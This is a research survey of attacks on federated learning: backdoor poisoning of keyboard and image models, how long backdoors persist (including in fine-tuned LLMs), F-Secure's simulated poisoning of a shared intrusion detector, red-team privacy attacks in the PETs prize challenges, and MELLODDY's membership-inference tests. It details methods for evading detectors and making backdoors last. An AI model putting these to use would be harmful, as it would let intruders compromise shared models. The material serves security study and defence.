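Dao and colleagues tested backdoors with and without norm bounding. They gave the attacker 10% of the clients, again with random selection, and started the attack only after the model had finished its normal training. In the repeated attacks, which ran for 300 rounds, hostile clients sent poisoned updates whenever the server picked them. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, averaged over the last 30 of those rounds.

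| Attack | Photos, plain averaging | Photos, norm bounding | Handwriting, plain averaging | Handwriting, norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, one round of scaled-up updates | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed trigger, repeated | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Distributed trigger, repeated | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Edge-case, repeated | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
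| Optimised patch (A3FL), repeated | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Optimised trigger from a generator (IBA), repeated | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Norm bounding completely defeats the one-off attack, which depends on a large update, but does little against most of the repeated attacks. In those, the malicious clients poison only 20 of every 64 training examples, so their updates look much like other clients' updates, and the backdoor builds up over many rounds.

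The distributed attack does badly on handwriting even without a defence. Its inventors had assumed that the server would pick all the hostile clients in the same round, so that the pieces of the trigger arrived together. When Dao and colleagues recreated those conditions, the attack worked better.

Optimised triggers did best overall, but only partly because of poisoning. These attacks search for a pattern that the model already tends to misread. On photos, such triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates. Keeping hostile clients out of training would therefore not make the model safe from these triggers.

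Some defences stopped more of the attacks but made the model less accurate. One method reverses the server's step on parameters where too few clients agree on the direction. It cut the success rate of every attack on handwriting models to nearly zero, except for IBA, which still worked 74% of the time. But when Dao and colleagues trained a handwriting model with this method and no attacker, it reached 27.9% accuracy, which is too low for commercial use, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

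Their closest test to a phone keyboard trained a next-word model on comments from 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". This worked more than 95% of the time and had little effect on ordinary predictions. The attack relied on scaled-up updates, so norm bounding might well have stopped it, as it did with image models.

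Neither Chen and colleagues nor Dao and colleagues tested a backdoor with fewer than 1% of clients hostile. The most important question these studies leave open is whether a backdoor would survive with 0.01% or 0.1% of clients hostile, the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones.

### How many phones an attacker would need

The table shows how many phones each hostile share represents for an app with a billion users and for a smaller model. The number of phones for the smaller model is a rough lower bound based on Google's Brazilian Portuguese keyboard model, which trained for 2,000 rounds with more than 12,000 phones per round. Each phone took part at most twice, so training must have used at least 12 million phones.

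| Hostile share | Out of 1 billion phones | Out of 12 million phones | Who used this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1,200 | Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling for altered updates |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 12,000 | Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling for corrupted data |
| 1% | 10 million | 120,000 | Chen and colleagues' lowest setting |
| 10% | 100 million | 1.2 million | Chen and colleagues' highest setting, and Dao and colleagues |
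| 25% | 250 million | 3 million | Several earlier attack studies |

Shejwalkar and colleagues discuss three ways an attacker could get control of real phones. The first is to buy them at about $25 each, so 100,000 would cost $2.5 million and 1,200 would cost $30,000, before electricity, connections and staff. The second is to pay for access to phones that somebody else has already infected, and the third is to infect a large number through a popular app. The attacker would have to keep infected phones hidden from anti-malware services, and would need skilled engineers to keep up with changes in the app and its training code. Anyone who managed all this could probably make money more directly, for instance by stealing logins.

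An insider at the company that makes the app might reach a much larger share of phones. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a person could probably control the training server too, and would then not need to poison updates.

The cheapest attack would use no phones, only software that pretends to be many of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep such fake clients out. They argue that an operator who had let in millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. The advice is sensible, but the assumption leaves the cheapest attack out of their estimates. Fake accounts do exist in such numbers elsewhere, and the researchers cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year.

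The main barrier to fake clients is device attestation, in which a phone supplies evidence that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. In 2021 the Android service for this was called SafetyNet. A server that requires attestation should turn away both imitation phones and real phones with altered software. An attacker who wants to write updates directly therefore has to defeat the check as well as obtain the phones. Attestation does not protect against corrupted data, because a genuine phone with unmodified software will pass even if its owner types misleading text.

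These costs protect smaller systems much less. Ceilings of 0.01% and 0.1% on the share of compromised phones are plausible for an app the size of Gboard. For an app with 34,000 users, the number of clients in the FEMNIST simulation, those percentages amount to 3 and 34 phones.

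## Poisoning a shared intrusion detector, and what a backdoor is worth

An intrusion detector is a more tempting target for poisoning than a phone keyboard. Poisoning a keyboard could take thousands of phones, and it is hard to see who would pay for them. But anyone planning to break into a computer would want its detector to ignore them, and in 2020 researchers at F-Secure showed that a single hostile client could make it do so.

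They did the work for SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data, and for Project Blackfin, F-Secure's own research programme. F-Secure published the attacks on 6 October 2020.

### How the detector scored programs

Programs often start other programs. A web browser may open a PDF reader, for example, which is harmless. Microsoft Word very rarely starts the Windows command line, and when it does, somebody has probably opened a malicious document. The detector looked for pairs like this, in which both programs are common but the combination is rare.

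For 24 hours, each client kept counts of which programs started which, then sent its table of counts to a server. The server added the tables and sent the totals to every client. This is a very simple form of federated learning, in which the update is a table of counts and there is no neural network.

Apart from some small correction constants, the score for program A starting program B was

$$\text{score}(A,B)=\frac{n_{AB}/N}{(n_A/N)\,(n_B/N)}$$

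where $n_{AB}$ is the number of times A started B, $n_A$ is the number of times A started anything, $n_B$ is the number of times anything started B, and $N$ is the total number of launches. A score of 1 means that A starts B as often as chance would predict. Suppose there are 22 million launches, A accounts for 200,000 of them, and B is the program started in 100,000. If A has started B only once, the score is 0.0011, which is very suspicious. If one client falsely reports 1,000 more such launches, the score rises to about 1.08 and the pair looks ordinary.

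The server ranked all launches by score and sorted them into anomaly categories. The top 90% went into category 1, the least suspicious. Category 10 held the next 9%, and each later category (20, 30, 40 and so on) held about a tenth as many launches as the one before.

The data came from 247 real clients and contained 22,478,835 launches of 41,975 different pairs, an average of 91,007 launches per client.

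### Three ways to disguise a launch

The simulated attacker controlled one client and planned to make one common program start another that it normally never starts. The attacker could see the current global model but not what the other clients would report next.

The simplest approach was to report extra launches of the suspicious pair itself. The attacker used the current model to calculate how many were needed. This worked only about half the time, because the other clients' counts had changed by the next round. When the researchers added 20% to the calculated number, it worked every time. Of the two pairs F-Secure gives numbers for, one needed 410 false launches to reach category 20 and 3,244 to reach category 1, while the other needed 13,683 and 145,920.

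Another approach was to report negative counts for the two programs, making them look rarer than they were. This succeeded in 70% of cases when the target was category 1 and 80% when it was category 20. But a server can easily block it by rejecting negative counts, which no honest client would send.

The most interesting approach left the suspicious pair alone and added launches of other pairs that scored even lower. The categories depend on rank, so the suspicious pair moved up as the attacker put more launches beneath it. The number required follows from the size of the categories:

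| Category to reach | Share of launches that must rank lower | Number of launches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01% | About 2,250 |
| 20 | 0.1% | About 22,500 |
| 10 | 1% | About 225,000 |
| 1 | 10% | About 2.25 million |

In one test, the attacker added 9,047 launches spread over 616 pairs, and the suspicious pair moved from category 50 to 30. In another, 345,466 launches spread over 3,258 pairs moved a different pair from category 40 to 10. Both results fit the table.

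The 9,047 false launches were about a tenth of what an average client reported, but one very busy client raised that average by reporting 5.6 million launches, a quarter of the total. Without that client, the average falls to about 68,600 and the false launches come to 13% of it, so the attack was slightly less stealthy than the first comparison suggests. The same suspicious pair was the one that reached category 20 with only 410 false launches, so adding other pairs took far more false data and achieved less. The advantage of adding other pairs is that the pair the attacker intends to use never appears in the attacker's table.

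### Why the usual defences did badly

Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, tested defences on a larger group of 3,149 clients. They renumbered the categories from 1 to 10 and chose five suspicious pairs, each reported by only one to five honest clients.

One defence replaced the sum of the counts with their median. Against one hostile client, this kept all five pairs in category 5. With five hostile clients, four of the pairs fell to category 1 or 2, and with ten, all five fell to category 1. Ten clients are only 0.3% of the total, but they easily outnumber the honest clients that report a rare pair. The median also changed a pair's category by an average of 0.92 when nobody was attacking, which would make the detector less useful.

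Scaling every table to the same total is the closest equivalent to norm bounding here, and it failed even against one hostile client. It shrinks the tables of busy honest clients, which gives the attacker's false counts more influence. Norm bounding's good results against untargeted poisoning on phones therefore don't carry over to this kind of model.

A purpose-built detector of poisoned tables did much better. It learned what share of a normal client's launches falls into each suspicious category, and rejected tables that differed. In *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, Patel (2021) reports that it caught all 1,000 poisoned tables for every pair tested, but at that setting it also rejected about 6% of honest tables. A more lenient setting rejected only 0.1% of honest tables and, in a smaller test, still caught 4,477 of 4,500 poisoned ones.

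### Whether the attack affected a live product

Neither F-Secure's 2020 publications nor Patel's April 2021 follow-up reports any effect on a live product. The researchers generated all the poisoned tables themselves, and F-Secure describes the attacks as simulated.

Marchal and colleagues ran their defence on live data for three months, from July to October 2020, with more than 40,000 tables arriving a day. They call the system an "experimental implementation" and do not say whether any F-Secure product relied on it. Nobody deliberately poisoned the system as part of the test. The defence rejected about 40 tables a day, and the researchers investigated 20 of the clients that it flagged repeatedly. They found servers doing maintenance, new software, a malfunctioning computer and two clients undergoing authorised security tests, but no poisoning.

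This was therefore an experiment with unusually realistic data rather than a recorded attack. Marchal and colleagues had no real poisoned tables to train their defence on, and described knowledge of practical attacks on widely used machine-learning systems as "close to non-existent".

### When poisoning pays

Shejwalkar and colleagues' doubt about whether poisoning a keyboard would pay applies to every backdoor. An attacker's expected gain is roughly

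$$E = pV - C - qL$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is the payoff, $C$ is the cost, $q$ is the chance of being caught and $L$ is the loss if caught. *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) uses a similar calculation in a game between attacker and defender. The attacker there pays a fixed cost for each client it poisons, and some of that money is wasted because the server does not admit every client.

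The cost of adding attacker-controlled clients varies greatly between systems. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) consider cheap fake clients impractical against Gboard or Siri but possible against applications built on less secure third-party software. Marchal and colleagues note that if an intrusion detector is sold commercially, an attacker could buy licences for extra clients.

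Even a profitable backdoor has to compete with easier crimes. Suppose a gang wants to break into companies that share an intrusion detector, and each successful break-in is worth $500,000. The numbers below are invented:

| | Poison the detector first | Break in without poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 25% |
| Expected payoff per victim | $150,000 | $125,000 |
| Cost per break-in | $10,000 | $10,000 |
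| Expected loss from being caught (20% × $200,000) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| One-off cost of poisoning | $50,000 | None |
| Expected gain from one victim | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Expected gain from five victims | $450,000 | $375,000 |

With one victim, poisoning is profitable but still the worse choice. The two options are equal at two victims, and poisoning is better with three or more, because the gang pays for it only once and every company receives the same model. A backdoor is therefore worth most to an attacker who can use it many times before it disappears.

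### Who would profit from each kind of model

The table compares five possible targets. The easier attacks are the ones that a practical criminal would probably consider first.

| Target | Who would profit | Easier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard | A company smearing a rival, or a propagandist | Fake reviews and social media accounts; malware, if the aim is to steal what people type |
| Credit model | Organised loan fraudsters | Stolen identities, forged payslips or a bribed loan officer |
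| Medical classifier | Someone billing for unnecessary treatment | Falsifying the claim or patient record; stealing records or locking them for ransom |
| Intrusion detector | Anyone planning repeated break-ins | Phishing for a password and logging in as an employee |
| Training run that pays for updates | A participant who wants payment without work, or someone betting against the run's token | Copying other people's updates; stealing tokens |

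A keyboard backdoor has the weakest case for profit. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical firm, EvilCorporation, that alters its employees' phones so that everyone's keyboard completes the name of its competitor, GoodCorp, with "steals from customers". This would be worth something to EvilCorporation, but only people already typing GoodCorp's name would see it, and they could easily post screenshots. The firm could get similar publicity from fake reviews.

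The company running the server would have a better commercial motive. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that uses clients' updates to make imitation training examples, then plants advertisements in a question-answering model. But the company could also add advertisements by editing the model directly or changing the instructions it receives when answering.

A backdoor could make a credit model approve any applicant with an unusual combination of details. One approval would be worth at most the amount of the loan, so the fraudsters would need many. Each loan leaves an application and a bank account, and when the borrowers stop paying, the bank can look for what they had in common. Forged documents have the same drawback but do not require access to a bank's training system.

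It's harder to think of a good financial motive for corrupting a medical classifier. A clinic that wants to overcharge insurers can alter its own records, and a fraudster still has to get the false diagnosis past a doctor. The harm to patients could be severe, so the classifier is a more attractive target for sabotage or extortion than for fraud.

The intrusion detector is the best counterexample to the claim that backdoors have little value. Criminals already make money from break-ins, a backdoor in the detector would help them do it, and they may need to control only a few clients. But they would still have to get in, and intruders can often replace an unusual pair of programs with a more ordinary pair that does the same job. Someone with a stolen password may not need to start any suspicious programs.

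In a run that pays for updates, such as Templar, a backdoor doesn't increase a cheater's income. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) describes a lightweight check on updates, combined with payments that make poisoning unprofitable. In simulations, this mechanism kept accuracy high even when half the clients were hostile. Somebody who had bet on the token's price falling could still profit from wrecking the run if the bet paid more than the income they lost.

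### How long a backdoor lasts

A backdoor often fades after the attacker leaves, because honest clients keep training the model. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a backdoor that depends on one parameter. The attacker raises the parameter, and an honest client later lowers it again because a lower value fits that client's data better. If each round had a 5% chance of undoing the change, the backdoor would have about an even chance of lasting 14 rounds. If the chance were 0.5%, it would have about an even chance of lasting 139.

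In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), one hostile client scaled up its update in a single round, and the backdoor's success rate jumped to almost 100% before gradually declining. Backdoors in a word-prediction model faded faster if triggered by a common phrase, which honest users also type. Even a fairly poor backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

Neurotoxin makes backdoors last longer by leaving alone the parameters that moved furthest in the previous round, since honest clients are likely to change those again. Zhang and colleagues tested this on next-word models trained on Reddit comments, with a limit on the size of updates. They counted the rounds until the backdoor worked less than half the time:

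| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Trigger of a single common word | 32 | 122 |
| 100 devices per round instead of 10 | 56 | 154 |
| A little random noise added by the server | 13 | 41 |

In the test with 100 devices per round, only 150 of 300,000 updates (0.05%) were hostile. This share is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, so a very small share of hostile updates can plant a backdoor in some conditions. But the attacker had exactly one device in each of 150 rounds, which would be very unlikely under random selection.

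Dao and colleagues give other reasons to be cautious about Neurotoxin's results. The original experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor. When Dao and colleagues gave each hostile client its own data, the method became less effective because the clients no longer avoided the same parameters.

A lifespan of 154 rounds is also fairly short compared with the 2,000 rounds of Google's Brazilian Portuguese keyboard model. For the backdoor to work reliably in the released model, the attacker would have to keep poisoning it into the last 8% of training, and outsiders may not know when training will end. The backdoor could also fade faster or slower with thousands of phones per round. Once Google releases a model containing a backdoor, the backdoor stops fading and remains until a new version replaces the model.

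Some backdoors hardly fade. Dao and colleagues continued training for 300 rounds after each attack stopped and measured how many rounds the backdoor kept working more than half the time. The maximum possible result was 299 rounds.

| Attack | Photos, plain averaging | Photos, norm bounding | Handwriting, plain averaging | Handwriting, norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 263 | 127 | 48 | 51 |
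| Edge-case | 0 | 0 | 198 | 184 |
| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 299 | 299 | 40 | 78 |
| Optimised trigger from a generator (IBA) | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 |

The zeros for edge-case attacks on photos mostly reflect how weak the backdoor was to begin with, since it barely passed 50% during the attack. Honest training does not necessarily correct the existing mistakes that optimised triggers exploit. Dao and colleagues also found that a high server learning rate lets the attacker plant a backdoor faster but makes it fade faster.

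Backdoors lasted even longer in other experiments. In *Infighting in the Dark* (2024), two attacks on undefended image models still worked more than 90% of the time 900 rounds after the attackers stopped. One of them was A3FL, and Dao and colleagues found an error in its published code that made the attack look stronger. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), which simulated surveillance systems, success rates above 40% fell quickly, but lower ones persisted for hundreds of rounds, and one backdoor never settled below 20% in 919 rounds. A backdoor that works one time in five could be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for one who gets a single attempt.

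Outside federated learning, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes backdoors in language models that still worked 99–100% of the time after further training on programming and mathematics. In one harsher test, the owner retrained the whole model without any of the original task's data, which lowered the figure to 67% but also damaged the model's ordinary performance.

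Backdoor fading protects phone models better than models shared by a few organisations (cross-silo systems), because an attacker inside a member bank or hospital can renew the backdoor every round until training ends. The other members may be able to weaken it afterwards with a little extra training on their own clean data, which gradually suppressed the planted advertisements in *When the Aggregator Cheats*.

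F-Secure's detector discards old data in a different way. Each client's table covers a moving window of recent activity, so false launches drop out of the totals when they leave the window. The intruder would have to keep reporting them or attack before they expire. One day may be enough for a single break-in, but the gang in the example above needs time to reach at least three victims before poisoning becomes the better choice.

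### Attackers who do not need a profit

The calculation is different for an attacker who values the damage itself. The users who poisoned Microsoft's Tay earned nothing, but they only had to send a few messages and they enjoyed the result. The keyboard backdoors that Zhang and colleagues tested, which complete phrases about nationalities and skin colours with insults, would appeal to the same kind of person. Someone like this is a realistic threat to a system that anyone can join cheaply, but is unlikely to buy a thousand phones.

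Extortion requires more planning. The attacker has to convince the operator that a backdoor exists. The obvious way is to demonstrate it, but that gives the operator an example to study and a reason to restore an earlier copy of the model. Without a demonstration, the operator may decide the threat is a bluff. But it is hard to prove that a model has no backdoor, so a hospital might pay rather than take the risk. Criminals who lock an organisation's files can make a simpler threat, because the victim sees the damage immediately.

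State actors are the most serious exception. A government can pay the costs from its intelligence budget, its staff may be beyond the reach of foreign courts, and the payoff could be a military advantage that nobody can value in money. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, considers poisoning of military systems, national infrastructure and government finance, including poisoning that stays dormant until a chosen time. In a federated system that keeps training, a backdoor would survive until then only if it were one of the durable kinds or the attacker kept a client in the federation.

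States also have alternatives to poisoning. An intelligence service that can break into an organisation's training server could change the model directly, or just read the organisation's files. Poisoning makes more sense if the service controls one member of a consortium but cannot reach the others, or if it wants a shared intrusion detector to keep missing its tools at many organisations. The service would also have strong reasons to keep the backdoor secret, so low profits cannot explain the lack of recorded attacks by states.

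## Security tests in hospital, drug-company and bank consortia

A consortium of a few hospitals, drug companies or banks that know one another is harder for an attacker to get into than a federated system for phone keyboards, but it has more to steal. In MELLODDY, ten drug companies trained shared models from 2019 to 2022 on data from decades of research, and patents did not yet cover most of that data.

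### What contracts can prevent

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that altered updates are unlikely to be a major risk in such a group, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They offer this as a judgement and not as an experimental result. (They did simulate corrupted data in cross-silo training, and report that it had no effect even with plain averaging.)

In *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (2022), MELLODDY's privacy researchers Pejo, Remeli and colleagues left poisoning out of their assessment because a company that corrupts its data loses more accuracy than the other members do. A company that needs a good model therefore has no reason to poison it.

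Neither argument covers an intruder who has taken over a member's computers, because the intruder has signed no agreement and doesn't need the model. In a consortium of ten equally weighted members, each member supplies 10% of the update in every round, a thousand times the share of altered updates that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. Professional maintenance makes the break-in harder, but NVIDIA FLARE, which is professional software, had a severe flaw that any account holder could have exploited.

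A contract binds a malicious employee, but it deters only people who expect to be caught. Secure aggregation makes getting caught less likely because it hides individual updates, so nobody can tell which member sent a bad one.

The incentive argument also depends on how much a member would lose by spoiling the model. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that MELLODDY's shared models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive than models the companies trained alone. Companies with the most data may have gained less. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, says, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." Such a company could sabotage its rivals with little loss to itself and go on using its own model.

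Making the shared models worse in general would probably not achieve much, though, because each MELLODDY member could test them against its own and keep whichever did better on each task. This check would not reliably catch a backdoor, and phone users do not have it.

The most plausible attacker is a member that wants to learn a competitor's secrets. It sends honest updates, as the protocol requires, and studies whatever it gets back. A contract can forbid this, but the other members cannot see what the attacker does on its own computers.

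### The prize-challenge attack teams

In 2022 and 2023 the US and British governments ran linked contests in which some teams built privacy-protecting federated systems and others attacked them. One task was to spot suspicious payments by combining a payment messaging network's records with account data from banks, and the other was to predict infections in a pandemic. All the data was synthetic. The pandemic data described a simulated population of more than 7 million people in Virginia.

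Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* reports that seven American systems reached the attack phase, four for payments and three for the pandemic. The attackers could study the designs from November 2022 and had full access to the code for two and a half weeks in February 2023. DrivenData's *Problem Description* for the British contest promised attackers the source code, trained models, test data and every message between the clients and the server.

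A hostile consortium member might well have the code too, but would not normally have everyone's messages. The attackers also did not need to break into anything or avoid detection. The British rules covered only privacy attacks, so the contest provides little evidence about poisoning.

A group from ETH Zurich won the American attack prize. Entmoot, a team of one doctor, came second by tracing the logic of the source code, looking for small mistakes in how the builders had applied sound methods. Blackbird Labs came third. It imitated attacks its members had seen in practice and assumed an attacker seeking profit. In Britain, the Irish company Trūata apparently won first place, according to Global Security Mag's *Irish tech company Trūata wins first place*.

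The ETH team's main target was a flag that banks attach to each account, which marks it as normal or abnormal. Their attacks recovered it with near-perfect accuracy. They have not published the method, but the design by another entrant, Visa Research, shows how a flag could leak in principle:

1. The messaging network calculates two possible updates, one for a normal account and one for an abnormal account.
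2. A cryptographic procedure selects the right one without revealing the flag, and adds noise.
3. Suppose the candidates for one parameter are +0.4 for normal and −0.2 for abnormal, and the result is +0.37. If the noise is usually smaller than 0.1, the account is almost certainly normal.

Differential privacy puts a ceiling on this kind of guessing. If both values of the flag are equally likely beforehand, and the guarantee covers the flag, an attacker can be right at most

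$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

of the time, where $\varepsilon$ is epsilon. That is 73% for an epsilon of 1 and 99.3% for an epsilon of 5. All the top teams used differential privacy, so near-perfect recovery suggests that epsilon was large, that the noise protected something other than the flag, or that the code contained a mistake. (If nearly all accounts were normal, accuracy would also be a flattering measure, because an attacker could score well by always guessing "normal".)

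In the pandemic task, the ETH team showed that the systems did no better than models each organisation could train alone with less risk to privacy.

Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023), in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs*, write that their ETH team "significantly compromise[d] all the systems we evaluated". They also describe some of the systems as relatively secure but nearly as inaccurate as a random model, so it is unclear how many leaked data. A non-disclosure agreement prevents the team from giving details.

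The judges used the results of the attacks to choose the final winners. Dekoninck and Dimitrov say their reports recommended fixes, or advised against using a system if the problem was built in. Neither they nor Qi describes any repairs that followed.

### A later test with published numbers

NIST ran a similar exercise in 2025 with genetic data, and one of the most successful attackers, Bertoli (2026), published detailed results in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*. Bertoli took the role of a dishonest server working with one dishonest client. The four clients had trained models to predict the colour of a soybean's seed coat from 125,767 gene variants. Bertoli could query each client's model but not see its parameters.

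The task was membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. For each of 73 records, Bertoli had to say which client had trained on it, if any. The table's last column comes from Bertoli's own simulation of ordinary federated training on the same data.

| Protection | Records identified correctly | Accuracy of the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 of 73 (53%) | About 93% |
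| Epsilon of 200 | 28 of 73 (38%) | 80–85% |
| Epsilon of 10 | 18 of 73 (25%) | 16–47% |

Random guessing would identify about 26% of the records, so an epsilon of 10 stopped the attack, but it also ruined the model. The clients trained for 100 passes over very small datasets, which favoured the attacker because it encourages a model to memorise its examples.

According to NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), a hospital system may have only 50 or 100 people with the condition being studied, each with millions of genetic values. Google could protect its keyboard models by spreading privacy noise over thousands of phones per round, but a group of a few hospitals has too few participants to do that.

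Attacking such a system may not take much expertise. One entrant in the exercise built what NIST calls a highly successful attack with GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model.

### MELLODDY's privacy assessment

MELLODDY is the better test of a real consortium, because competitors including Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca used it on their own confidential data. Researchers in the project's privacy team, led by the CrySyS Lab in Budapest, carried out the attacks. They considered attacks by a member company and by the server, but not by outside hackers.

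The companies shared only the first part of the model, called the trunk. Each kept its own second part private and used it to turn the trunk's output into predictions for its own experiments. Secure aggregation hid each company's update, and an extra mask known only to the members also hid the sum of the updates from the server.

A competitor would mainly want to know whether a rival was working on a particular compound. Pejo and colleagues gave this risk their highest severity rating and tried three attacks.

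The first attack compared how the finished trunk responded to compounds it had and had not trained on. It told the two groups apart with 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and required a good supply of similar data.

The second used the combined update and needed no training data at all:

1. The attacker converts the compound into a fingerprint, a list of 32,000 positions that are nearly all zero. On average, fewer than 70 are not.
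2. If every compound in a training batch has a zero at some position, the trunk's weights for that position do not change in that round.
3. The attacker checks the positions where the target compound is not zero. If more than half of the weights changed at every one of them, the compound was probably in the batch.

This attack was right 82% of the time in a test where half the batches contained the compound. It detected the compound every time it was present, but raised a false alarm on about 35% of the other batches. If a competitor tested a long list of compounds and only 1 in 100 was in a given batch, about 1 alarm in 36 would be correct.

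A positive result at this stage shows only that some member used the compound. In *Privacy @ MELLODDY*, Pejó, Remeli and Ács explain that the project's main privacy goal was to prevent anyone from linking the compound to a particular company.

In the third attack, the attacker got around that protection by waiting for a member to leave, even though secure aggregation worked correctly throughout. In Pejo and colleagues' example, the alarm went off in 26 of the 30 passes through the data before the departure and in none of the 30 afterwards. The odds of that happening by chance are less than one in a trillion, so the compound almost certainly belonged to the company that left.

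These attacks test guesses about known compounds and do not reveal unknown ones. Pejo and colleagues also ran them on ChEMBL, a public database, which they split among ten imaginary companies. They warn that results on real company data could differ. Their model's trunk had 40 units, compared with the 6,000 they give as an example of a typical size.

Oldenhof and colleagues cite the same assessment for an attack accuracy above 90% against a single company's update. That is higher than the 62% and 82% in the assessment's main results, though a single company's batch is smaller and so should be easier to attack. The assessment also estimates a 93% chance that at least one of the first two attacks would succeed. This overstates the risk, because the same formula gives a 75% chance that at least one of two guesses made by coin toss would be right.

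### What MELLODDY changed

Differential privacy was not a practical answer. With a little noise, epsilon was 184,365, which guarantees almost nothing. With enough noise to bring it down to 7.3, the model became useless. Pejo and colleagues therefore tried sending only part of each update:

| What each company sends | Accuracy of the model | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.8% | 62.0% | 82.4% |
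| Only values above a threshold | 73.4% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| The largest values (setting of 0.2) | 55.1% | 58.6% | 50.6% |
| A shared random subset (setting of 0.2) | 54.3% | 60.4% | 50.0% |

The threshold worked best by far. It made the second attack no better than guessing and slightly improved the model. Oldenhof and colleagues report that MELLODDY's platform nevertheless used the random subset, because secure aggregation hides which values are zero and the companies had to send values from the same positions. The researchers also list this kind of compression as an option still to explore, so it is unclear how much of the real training relied on it.

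The defence against the third attack was partly legal. Contracts can require companies to join or leave only in groups, so that a compound that disappears from the updates could have belonged to any of the companies leaving. All members also had to stay connected throughout training. Contracts here protect the consortium by controlling who is present, which every member can check, rather than by forbidding members to try to learn about each other's data.

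### Reviews of systems in regular use

MELLODDY also paid an outside company, cirosec, to attack the platform itself before each yearly run. In *IT security of the MELLODDY platform*, Dieckmann and Göller describe two weeks of code review and attempted break-ins, two weeks of repairs and one week of retesting. Training could then begin only if at least six of the ten companies voted in favour.

The auditors found problems, and the companies decided which ones to fix, but the findings stayed confidential. In each of the first two years, engineers also had to change the code after the audit to fix other faults. Experts from at least three member companies reviewed those changes, according to Oldenhof and colleagues, which would make it difficult for one dishonest employee to add malicious code unnoticed.

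An audit like this can prove that a vulnerability exists, which lets the owners fix it. An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it covers only what the auditors tried in a few weeks. Neither result shows whether a competitor has already been studying the updates. Finding that out would require investigating the members, not the platform.

A search up to 6 December 2026 found no consortium that had published a full security review of its live system after the system entered regular use. The search covered papers and project posts about MELLODDY, accounts of the prize challenges and NIST's genomics exercise. The privacy assessment of MELLODDY comes closest. It appeared in May 2022, after two of the project's three production runs, but it tested a simulation.

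The search did not cover security reviews of the newer drug-discovery federations that Amsen describes, which include FAITE, a pilot among five companies, and TuneLab, run by the drug company Eli Lilly. Lilly interviews TuneLab applicants about their scientific rigour and needs, and had accepted about 50 of more than 600 by April 2026. If TuneLab admits them one at a time while training a shared model, existing members could make the same kind of before-and-after comparison that exposed the departing company in MELLODDY's test.

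## How many reports to expect

The lack of recorded attacks is less surprising if there are few federated systems to attack. Roughly 10 to 100 are probably in regular use, with a combined running time of something like 40 to 400 years. That is few enough that there might be no published attacks even if a fair number have happened.

In these figures, a system is all the federated learning that one company or consortium runs, however many models it trains. A system is in regular use if it keeps training models for real users or real business. Searches of company statements and systematic reviews up to 6 December 2026 found no count of such systems, so the range is based on partial counts.

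### Phone systems

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) names Google, Apple and Meta as companies with production systems that train on phones and other devices. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes how Google used the method commercially, on a global scale, to improve search suggestions in its keyboard. Google also uses it to spot spoken keywords for a virtual assistant, select text on Android and suggest replies in Android's messaging app. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues) describes an implementation at Apple.

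The count depends heavily on whether it covers operators, products or models. Google is one operator with at least five federated products, and one of these, Gboard, had more than 30 models in at least 15 countries by February 2024, according to Xu and Zhang. Google has since begun training Gboard models in protected hardware on its servers, so some of them may no longer meet the strict definition of federated learning.

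### Hospital pilots and hospital systems

Health care has better counts, because several reviews have checked how many published studies got beyond simulation. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covered scientific, engineering and medical journals up to August 2023. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, from 2016 onward. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* has a narrower scope. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites another count, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*.

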